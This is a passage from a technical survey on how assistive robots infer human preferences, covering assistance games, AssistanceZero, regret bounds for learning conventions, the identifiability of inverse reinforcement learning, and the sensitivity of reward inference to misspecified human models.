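The copying assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, so this comparison doesn't show how well imitation works with plenty of data. Still, treating assistance as a game can make up for a lack of examples, since AssistanceZero needed recordings of good assistance only as data for its model of the person.

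Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants took significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant broke the other blocks like them. Earlier sections described this kind of inference from corrections, but here the assistant learned it in training, without a separate rule for pushes or corrections.

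This is the best evidence so far that robots could use assistance games at a useful scale. But it supports planning with a belief about what the person wants more than it supports treating the person as a second player who signals deliberately, because during training the person follows a fixed model and doesn't plan how to teach. In that respect, AssistanceZero is closer to Fern and colleagues' work on hidden goals than to the office-supplies example.

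A physical robot would also lack several of Minecraft's conveniences. In Minecraft, the assistant sees exactly where every block is, and either player can undo a mistake by breaking a block, whereas a robot that spills coffee on a laptop can't undo the damage. Training drew on a collection of complete house plans, each of which gave the true θ and an exact reward. Nobody has a comparable collection of what people want from a kitchen robot, so researchers would have to collect or invent one to train the same way.

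### When both sides have to learn

Planning a best pair of policies assumes that the person and the robot agree on which pair to use. If going left can mean "tea" and going right "coffee", the reverse works just as well, so the two have to settle on one convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes perfect coordination in advance and leaves this problem open.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how the two could arrive at a convention by playing repeatedly. In each of T rounds, the person sees that round's θ and acts, the robot sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The comparison is with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have picked with hindsight. For a fraction α, the *assistance regret* is

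$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big)$$

where π_A is the assistant's policy. If this grows more slowly than T, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least α times the best possible.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the learning pair is guaranteed about 0.57 in the long run. A robot's policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and the person uses whichever entry best suits that round's preference. Each entry adds less when the list already contains good alternatives. For problems with such diminishing returns, efficient algorithms can guarantee 63 percent of the best value without searching every list. With ten preferences and five actions each for the person and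 the robot, a full search would cover 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve if it is allowed to sometimes answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". NP is the class whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different. The limit applies to the hardest games, so it doesn't contradict the perfect score in the block task, where the right signals are easy to find. A home robot's games might also be much easier than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show whether they are.

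The guarantee can also take many rounds to become useful. Without prior coordination, the guaranteed average shortfall after T rounds shrinks in proportion to T to the power −¼, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. Ignoring the logarithm and the bound's omitted constants, a pair with five actions each would need about four billion rounds to bring the guaranteed shortfall below 0.1. If they start with a shared code linking sequences of human actions to robot policies, a similarly rough estimate is 250,000 rounds. Both figures are upper bounds, and real pairs might learn much faster.

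The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to build a robot. The robot's learning algorithm can be fairly general, but the person needs a specific one that computes good joint policies from past rounds and changes them rarely enough for the robot to keep up, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary user. The analysis also assumes that the robot sees the reward after each round. A mug robot doesn't receive a number for how much its owner liked the route, and if it did, much of the problem of inferring preferences would go away.

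The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but only if the sequence is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds. For example, the guarantee would not cover an owner who stops worrying about the laptop after watching the robot carry forty mugs safely around it.

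## Can behaviour reveal preferences at all?

All four views treat what people do as evidence of what they want, but there are two reasons to doubt this. A robot can't distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour, even with a perfect model of how its owner makes decisions. If it doesn't know how its owner makes decisions, almost any preference can explain anything the owner does.

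### Two owners who behave the same way

Suppose carrying the mug takes two steps. The owner moves it beside or above the laptop, then lowers the mug to the desk. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the second step counts nine tenths as much as the same reward on the first.

| Step | Owner who minds the route | Owner who minds the lowering |
|---|---|---|
| Move beside the laptop | 2 | 2 |
| Move above the laptop | 0 | 2.7 |
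| Lower from beside | 0 | 0 |
| Lower from above | 0 | −3 |
| Whole detour | 2 | 2 |
| Whole short route | 0 | 0 |

One owner dislikes coffee passing over the laptop. The other likes the quick route but hates lowering a full mug from above a keyboard, and these two effects cancel out (2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0). With β = 1, both owners take the detour 88 percent of the time, so a robot could not learn which of them it works for by watching this desk, however long it watched.

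The two columns differ by a *potential-based term*. To build one, give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 3 above the laptop and 0 everywhere else. Along a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

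Every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the person has no reason to choose differently.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the full theorem, which goes back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. For a fixed transition rule and discount factor, two reward functions give a Boltzmann-rational person the same choice probabilities if and only if, for some Φ,

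$$R_1(s,a) - R_2(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

The "if" part holds because the term shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between those values.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy π:

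$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

V(s) is how well the person can expect to do from state s onward, and the robot can give it any value in each state. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function contains 400 numbers. The choice probabilities fix only 300 of them, because the four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the other 100 stay free. Setting V to zero everywhere gives a person who never looks ahead and prefers the actions they take more often. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial answer fits the behaviour perfectly.

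The preferences of a person who never makes mistakes are even harder to infer. Their behaviour would be optimal if every action had zero reward, and also if the actions they chose had any positive reward and the rest had zero. If their choices have Boltzmann noise, fewer reward functions fit, because how often they pick the worse option shows how much worse they think it is.

### When the difference matters

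If the desk never changes, the robot can use either column. It can even add a known reward for working quietly, because the potential terms cancel out regardless of what else the reward contains.

Now suppose the owner buys a narrower desk, so the short route ends in the owner's hand and nobody has to lower anything. An owner who minds the route still prefers the detour, by 2 to 0, but one who minds the lowering now prefers the short route, by 2.7 to 2. A robot that learned the wrong column will choose the wrong route here, however many carries it watched at the old desk.

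The problem comes from attaching rewards to actions. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and others that adding a potential term leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment if the reward depends on where each action actually leads. But if a robot learns one number for "move above the laptop", that number depends on where the action used to lead. The robot may run into trouble even in an unchanged room, because a robot arm doesn't move like a human one. Some predictions still hold, and Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies several kinds that are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

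### Fixing the potential by assumption

Economists usually deal with this by choosing an *anchor action* in each state and declaring its reward known. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, which had a known price. Kang sets out how the rest follows when the anchor's reward is zero and β = 1:

1. Ratios of choice probabilities give the difference in value between any two actions in the same state.
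2. The anchor's value comes entirely from what happens afterwards, so V(s) = γ𝔼[V(s′) | s, anchor] − log π(anchor | s). This gives one equation per state, and together they have exactly one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted future value from each action's total value leaves its immediate reward.

In the mug example, if the anchor is "lower the mug" at both spots and "move above the laptop" at the start, the method returns the first column of the table, whichever owner the robot has.

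Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The disagreement doesn't matter at the old desk, but Rawat and Rust are right about the narrower one, because a robot working for the owner who minds the lowering would take the wrong route there.

Another option is to limit the form of the reward. The coffee-carrying robots described earlier learn eight weights or fewer, so they have little freedom to give each state an arbitrary reward. But if no feature measures how the mug comes down, the robot can't represent the second owner's preferences.

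Some machine-learning methods assume that reward depends only on the state, not the action. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, while a reward learned under the state-only restriction let the ant develop a new crawling gait. Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method also requires predictable transitions, a well-connected set of states and training that reaches an exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

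### Watching people in several environments

A robot can avoid some of these assumptions by watching the same person at both desks. At the narrower desk, the owner who minds the route takes the detour 88 percent of the time and the other owner 33 percent, so the robot could usually tell them apart after a few carries. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two sufficiently different transition rules, or two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

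Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), studied a learner that can put the person in any environment it chooses. The number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the target error. With ε = 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million raises that number by about 60 percent. Nobody can rearrange a home that freely, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen changes reveal more about a person's preferences than months of watching the same routine.

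*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) shows that behaviour still can't reveal preferences about variables that the person's actions don't affect, such as traffic noise outside. An owner may love quiet, but the noise changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so it never influences a choice. Missing this preference is harmless until the robot can change how much noise the owner hears, for example by controlling a window.

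All of this assumes that the person decides in the same, known way in each environment.

### Preferences and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

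Suppose an owner always takes the detour. At least three pairs explain this:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | What a robot serving that preference would do |
|---|---|---|
| Detour 2, short route 0 | Picks the best option | Take the detour |
| Detour −2, short route 0 | Picks the worst option | Take the short route |
| Nothing (both routes 0) | Takes the detour regardless | Take either |

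The Boltzmann model has the same gap. Reversing the sign of every reward and of β leaves every probability unchanged, and so does doubling every reward and halving β.

Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the robot's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

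The remedies for potential terms don't help here. An owner with reversed preferences who always picks the option they like least behaves like an ordinary owner at every desk, so watching more desks reveals nothing. Setting an anchor's reward to zero doesn't help either, because reversing the sign of zero leaves it unchanged. Economists avoid the problem by assuming that people maximize their rewards, which amounts to choosing the planner in advance.

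### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. This can help choose among reward functions when the planner is known. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give an efficient algorithm for finding a time-varying reward that fits the policy with as few changes as possible.

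Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't reveal a person's preferences if the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, is also unknown. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces it. But some pairs that tell us nothing about preferences are hardly any longer. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that just outputs the behaviour. Another combines a reward of one point for doing whatever the person does with a planner that chooses the actions that earn the point.

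A realistic account of a person has to contain much more. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to specify the size of every such bias, so a preference for short programs should favour the useless pairs.

This last step is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments rather than a proof. Even if it is wrong, simplicity wouldn't settle the sign of the reward, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra characters. A few characters could matter in principle, since under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which version is shorter would depend on details of the programming language, and those are a poor basis for deciding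 what somebody wants.

### Priors about human psychology

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A robot could be given some of these assumptions too. For example, the assumption that people usually do what gets them more of what they want is enough to rule out the owner who always picks the worst option.

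It doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes, which are more of a problem in practice. An owner who always takes the detour might accept almost no risk to the laptop, or might greatly overestimate the chance of a spill. A robot with a very steady arm should take the detour in the first case and the short route in the second.

Evidence about how someone makes decisions can help distinguish between preferences that lead to the same behaviour. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She might want the money and believe she has the better hand, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and believe he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a program, one could look at the code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects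 to win or to lose. Even then, one would have to assume that a variable named "probability of winning" means what its name suggests, and brains don't have variable names.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner along with the reward. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that attributes the missed deadline to the student putting too much weight on short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

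They used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, so a learner can also run it in reverse, adjusting the reward until the output matches what the person did. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because someone could be consistently perverse, so they tried two additional assumptions:

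- The robot knows the person's reward in some tasks. It learns the planner from those, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The robot starts with a nearly optimal planner and adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the demonstrators' planner led to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation worsened the inferred rewards far more than learning the bias improved them, even when the robot knew some of the rewards.

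That was a limitation of the neural planners of 2019, and better ones might change the result, but they wouldn't remove the need for the additional assumptions. The stronger assumption, that the reward is known in some tasks, resembles the calibration stage that Ghosal and colleagues used to estimate β. It relies on people pursuing a researcher's assigned reward in the same way they pursue what they actually want, which they may not do.

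A bias that the robot already understands can even help it infer a person's preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever their preferences are, while an optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, showing the observer where that reward is.

### Decisions made under uncertainty

People also reveal more when they aren't sure what will happen. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how to infer a person's priorities from a series of yes-or-no decisions, a problem known as *inverse decision theory*. One example is whether to quarantine a traveller. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision shows how the person deciding weighs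 public health against individual freedom.

Suppose the mug's lid may be loose and the owner must decide whether to go around the laptop. Let q be the probability of a leak and c the harm of an unnecessary detour, scaled so that the harm of a spill on the laptop is 1 − c. Going around is best for the owner whenever q is at least c. Owners with c = 0.1 and c = 0.6 behave identically when the lid is certainly tight or certainly off, but at q = 0.3 only the owner with c = 0.1 goes around.

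The robot therefore has to find the value of q at which the owner switches. Laidlaw and Russell proved that it can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c measures how often q falls close to c. If leak probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If a tenth as many decisions fall near the threshold, the robot needs about 740. If q is always 0 or 1, no amount of data will do.

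They extend this result to people who make systematic errors. For example, an emergency-room doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat someone for a heart attack, but use those two measurements as well as possible. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the result needs a further technical condition.

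This is the most encouraging reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, because it recovers exact preferences from flawed decisions. It still depends on a normative assumption, that the person picks the best rule among those they consider. Laidlaw and Russell show that a vaguer assumption, that the person's decisions are close to optimal, leaves c undetermined even with unlimited data.

The robot also has to know the true probabilities, and the owner has to judge them correctly. If the owner thinks lids leak twice as often as they do, the owner's threshold of 0.4 will look like 0.2 to the robot, which will mistake the false belief for caution.

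### People who are still learning

Someone with a new desk may not yet know which route to it they prefer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from watching such a person's actions when only the person sees the resulting rewards.

The first assumption is that the owner has low regret, meaning that their average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. This is too weak to reveal the owner's preferences. Suppose the owner takes the detour every time. The detour might be worth 1 and the short route 0, or both routes might be worth the same. The owner has no regret in either case, so whatever the observer predicts will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long it watches.

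The observer can still learn what to do. If it always recommends the owner's last action and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss will be at most 1 more than the bound on the owner's loss. This is enough to copy the owner, but it doesn't show how much the owner would give up to avoid the short route.

The picture improves if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on an estimate of the rewards that gradually becomes accurate. The observer can then count actions and take logarithms:

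$$\hat{R}(a) - \hat{R}(a') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\text{times the person chose } a}{\text{times the person chose } a'}$$

With β = 1, 88 detours in 100 carries imply a gap of about 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error goes to zero. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer needs roughly four times as many choices to halve its average error. The error bound gets worse when the person rarely picks some option, because rare choices are hard to count accurately.

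The guarantee assumes a known β. For tasks with several states, it also assumes that the values of the actions in each state add up to a known total, which fixes the quantity that a potential term would change. So the result covers people who are still learning, but it removes the ambiguity from potential terms by assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every action exactly, which real people don't.

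### What would settle the dispute

A fairly clear test for potential terms would be to fit reward functions to people's behaviour in some environments and see how well they predict behaviour in another where the same actions have different results. A robot that will only repeat familiar tasks with familiar equipment doesn't need a reward function that passes this test.

Not knowing a person's planner matters once a robot tries to do better than the person it learned from. A robot that copies its owner will repeat the owner's mistakes, but it never has to decide which actions were mistakes. Predicting behaviour can't settle which actions were mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planner and reward make identical predictions in every situation. Still, they hope that a few modest assumptions about people would let a robot infer the rest from data.

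Researchers could test such assumptions by deliberately causing a mistake. They could tell participants that a mug's sealed lid is loose, watch them carry the mug around a laptop, and have a robot infer both their preferences and their false belief. They would then reveal that the lid is sealed and check whether the robot had predicted the participants' new choices. If the same few assumptions worked for many kinds of induced mistake, designers would have good reason to build them into robots. The test would still assume that informed choices are a better guide to what people want than uninformed ones. That assumption is also normative, though few owners would object to it in a case like whether a lid is sealed.

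## How accurate must the model of the person be?

The assumptions designers build into a robot about human mistakes will never be exactly right. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches how the person really behaves, which is true of every human model described so far. How much this matters depends on whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the preferences the robot infers.

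Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a human model can't be judged only by how well it predicts what people do, because a preference is a hidden variable that the model uses to make its predictions. Fitting a well-specified model to enough behaviour also recovers the hidden variable. But if the model is misspecified, the best-fitting value of the preference, θ, may just compensate for the model's other faults, and more data of the same kind won't fix this.

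Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how people plan and misses two days, it gets only 98 right. A learner that selects models only by predictive accuracy will then choose the first model, and a robot that uses it might find the person more boring tasks to do.

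Steinhardt suggests judging a model by whether it predicts well across many different situations, including ones that haven't happened. For example, offering to do the boring task for the person would distinguish the two models, since someone who only wanted the goal would accept.

### Simulated people with known biases

Researchers can't easily test this on real people, because they don't know anyone's true θ or exactly which biases a participant has. Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore simulated biased people in *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational person values a state:

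$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s';\theta) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases:

- Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average gives a noisy person.
- Changing T gives an optimist, or someone who misjudges how much control they have.
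- Bending the rewards gives someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains.
- Replacing the sum over time with a maximum gives someone who cares only about the best moment.
- Lowering γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, gives a short-sighted person.

The simulated people acted in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate preferences. Chan and colleagues computed the robot's belief exactly, so any failure came from the human model, not from approximation. They scored the robot by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true preference. Lower scores are better, and a robot that learns nothing scores about 4.16 if all 64 candidates start out equally likely.

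Treating a biased person as noisily rational made the score much worse, and it could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. Suppose a cautious owner carries the mug over the laptop because they are overconfident about not spilling it. A robot that assumes β = 5 then becomes almost certain that the owner is hurried, as in the earlier calculation, and its log loss rises from 1.4 to 11.1.

A bias can also help a robot that models it correctly, as in the earlier example of the optimist and the hole. Chan and colleagues measured this in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. The observer considered four candidate preferences and knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

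| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about their preference, because they merged between the other two cars whatever it was. Inferring the preference from their driving was about as accurate as guessing among the four possibilities, which gives a log loss of 1.386. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cared less merged normally. Short-sighted drivers drove worse, but their behaviour was better evidence because it depended more on their preference.

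Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems a rational person's behaviour carries no information about θ while a biased person's behaviour reveals it completely. In the random problems, every bias except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, but many other strengths made inference worse.

A roughly correct model may be enough. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A robot also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness (planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply) than when it assumed the person was not short-sighted at all.

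### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask what happens as the human model gets close to the truth. They measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities π* and the assumed ones π̃:

$$D_{KL}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_{a} \pi^{*}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

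This is zero when the two match. The robot fits a single θ̃ by maximum likelihood, and the question is how far θ̃ can be from the true θ*.

Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε above zero. There is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every θ, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones in the data, but for whom

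$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\sup_{\theta,\theta'} \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2$$

The estimate is then wrong by more than 70 percent of the largest error possible.

The proof adds a quirk to the person's behaviour exactly where the data fall. Suppose the robot sees one carry, which passes 31.7 centimetres from the laptop, and its model makes that distance five times as likely for a cautious owner as for a hurried one (0.05 against 0.01 per centimetre). Suppose also that the owner is hurried but, once in every thousand carries, picks a distance within a band a hundredth of a millimetre wide around 31.7. The KL divergence is only about 0.004, but under the correct model, distances inside that band are 20 times as likely for a hurried owner as for a cautious one. The robot, using its own model, concludes that the owner is cautious. A narrower band with the same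 likelihood ratio makes the divergence even smaller.

This owner's carries almost never land in the band, so the quirk does no harm with most datasets. The second theorem therefore averages over datasets, and it adds a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For some c above zero, it bounds the expected squared error by a multiple of the model error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid s;\theta^{*}) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^{*}))\big]$$

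The average on the right is over states the person visits. The condition requires the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, to bend downward by at least c everywhere. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again at higher values of θ. Hong and colleagues give a small grid example that breaks this rule, where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Seeing the person go up then supports two separate ranges of θ, so a slight change in the model can move the best estimate from one to the other.

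With plenty of data, the proof is short. Let M(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. The estimate θ̃ is at the top of the dome, so

$$\frac{c}{2}\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 \le M(\tilde\theta) - M(\theta^{*}) \le D_{KL}$$

The second step holds because no model can predict the person better, on average, than the person's own choice probabilities do. M(θ*) fits worse than those probabilities by exactly the KL divergence, so moving to θ̃ can't improve the fit by more than that.

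The allowed error depends heavily on c. If θ is a single number, the detour's advantage over the short route, the bend in the Boltzmann curve is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the detour. If the robot considers advantages of up to 2 in either direction, c is about 0.105, and a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.44. If it considers advantages of up to 5, c falls to about 0.0066, and the same divergence allows an error of 1.7. Strong preferences are harder to measure because the person almost never chooses the other option. Because the theorem bounds the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter.

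Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would be enough to identify the true θ if the human model were correct. This assumption sets aside the ambiguities described in the previous section.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. For the human version, they recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its model of the pilot started as a near-optimal player, and they gradually mixed in the imitation of real players. As the model became more human, the error in the inferred location fell smoothly.

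This is encouraging, but θ was a single number and the models improved along a straight line towards the right answer. Someone designing a human model doesn't know where the right answer is, and could fix one bias while making another worse.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Chan and colleagues found very bad inferences and Hong and colleagues found mostly stable ones, mainly because they studied different sizes of error in the model of the person. An optimist or a very short-sighted driver behaves quite unlike a noisily rational person, so the KL divergence between the two is large and the stability theorem allows a large inference error. When Chan and colleagues used a model closer to the truth, inference improved, as Hong and colleagues would expect. The short-sighted driver's choices may also violate log-concavity, in which case the theorem would not apply.

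The two papers also score errors differently. One uses log loss, which penalizes unjustified confidence, and the other uses squared distance, which measures how wrong the estimate is. Suppose the detour's true advantage to an owner is 1.0, but the owner slightly exaggerates the risk of a spill and chooses as if the advantage were 1.3. If the robot considers only these two values, then after 1,000 carries it will typically favour 1.3 by about 3,000 to 1. Its log loss is about 8, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by ignoring the data. But its estimate is off by only 0.3, which may not change anything it does.

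Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that squared distance is also the wrong measure, because a tiny reward function and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and is never more than 1. They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, means that the inferred reward function is no longer guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and 0.5 is a very large distance on this scale. The same holds for errors in the assumed effects of actions.

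The potential terms from the previous section explain why. Suppose the owner has γ = 0.9 and values the detour at 2 and the short route at 0, but the robot assumes γ = 0.91. The robot could learn that the short route gives 910 on the first step and −1,000 on the second. With γ = 0.91, these add up to 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward function fits the owner's behaviour perfectly. But with the owner's γ, the short route is worth 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, which ranks it above the detour.

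No real owner has preferences like these, so a robot that describes preferences with a few sensible features would never consider them. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function must then be among those that remain. Without such limits, Hong and colleagues' formula for discount errors can allow a KL divergence far too large to be useful, up to 200 with two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99.

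Skalse and Abate also note that a wrong β does no harm in their setting, because a learner that knows all of the person's choice probabilities will get only the scale of the rewards wrong. This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' warning about setting β too high, which concerns robots that have seen only a few choices.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can also misunderstand someone's choice because it is wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys the smaller and more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

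The same thing could happen with the mug. If boxes block the detour and the robot's camera misses them, the robot lowers its probability of "cautious" from 0.25 to 0.05 when it sees the owner take the short route. The probability should stay at 0.25, because the owner had no other route to choose.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the options the robot assumed they had, using grid worlds with lava and 24 cases of each kind. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the robot often did as well as it would have with the right list. They also proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one while the robot assumes the other.

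The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best option and the robot's list also left out some options the person had considered. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person had considered. A few very large losses, up to 24.7, account for much of the higher average. In these cases, the person's choice could be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

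Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming the person considered too many options. This protects against the worst kind of mismatch, but it is also the mistake in the peanut example. In another of their examples, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had considered and rejected a safer path that ended elsewhere. The robot learned badly there too, with a loss of 0.67.

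### False beliefs about the robot

People who rate or correct a robot may be wrong about what it can do. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, even though it did the best it could.

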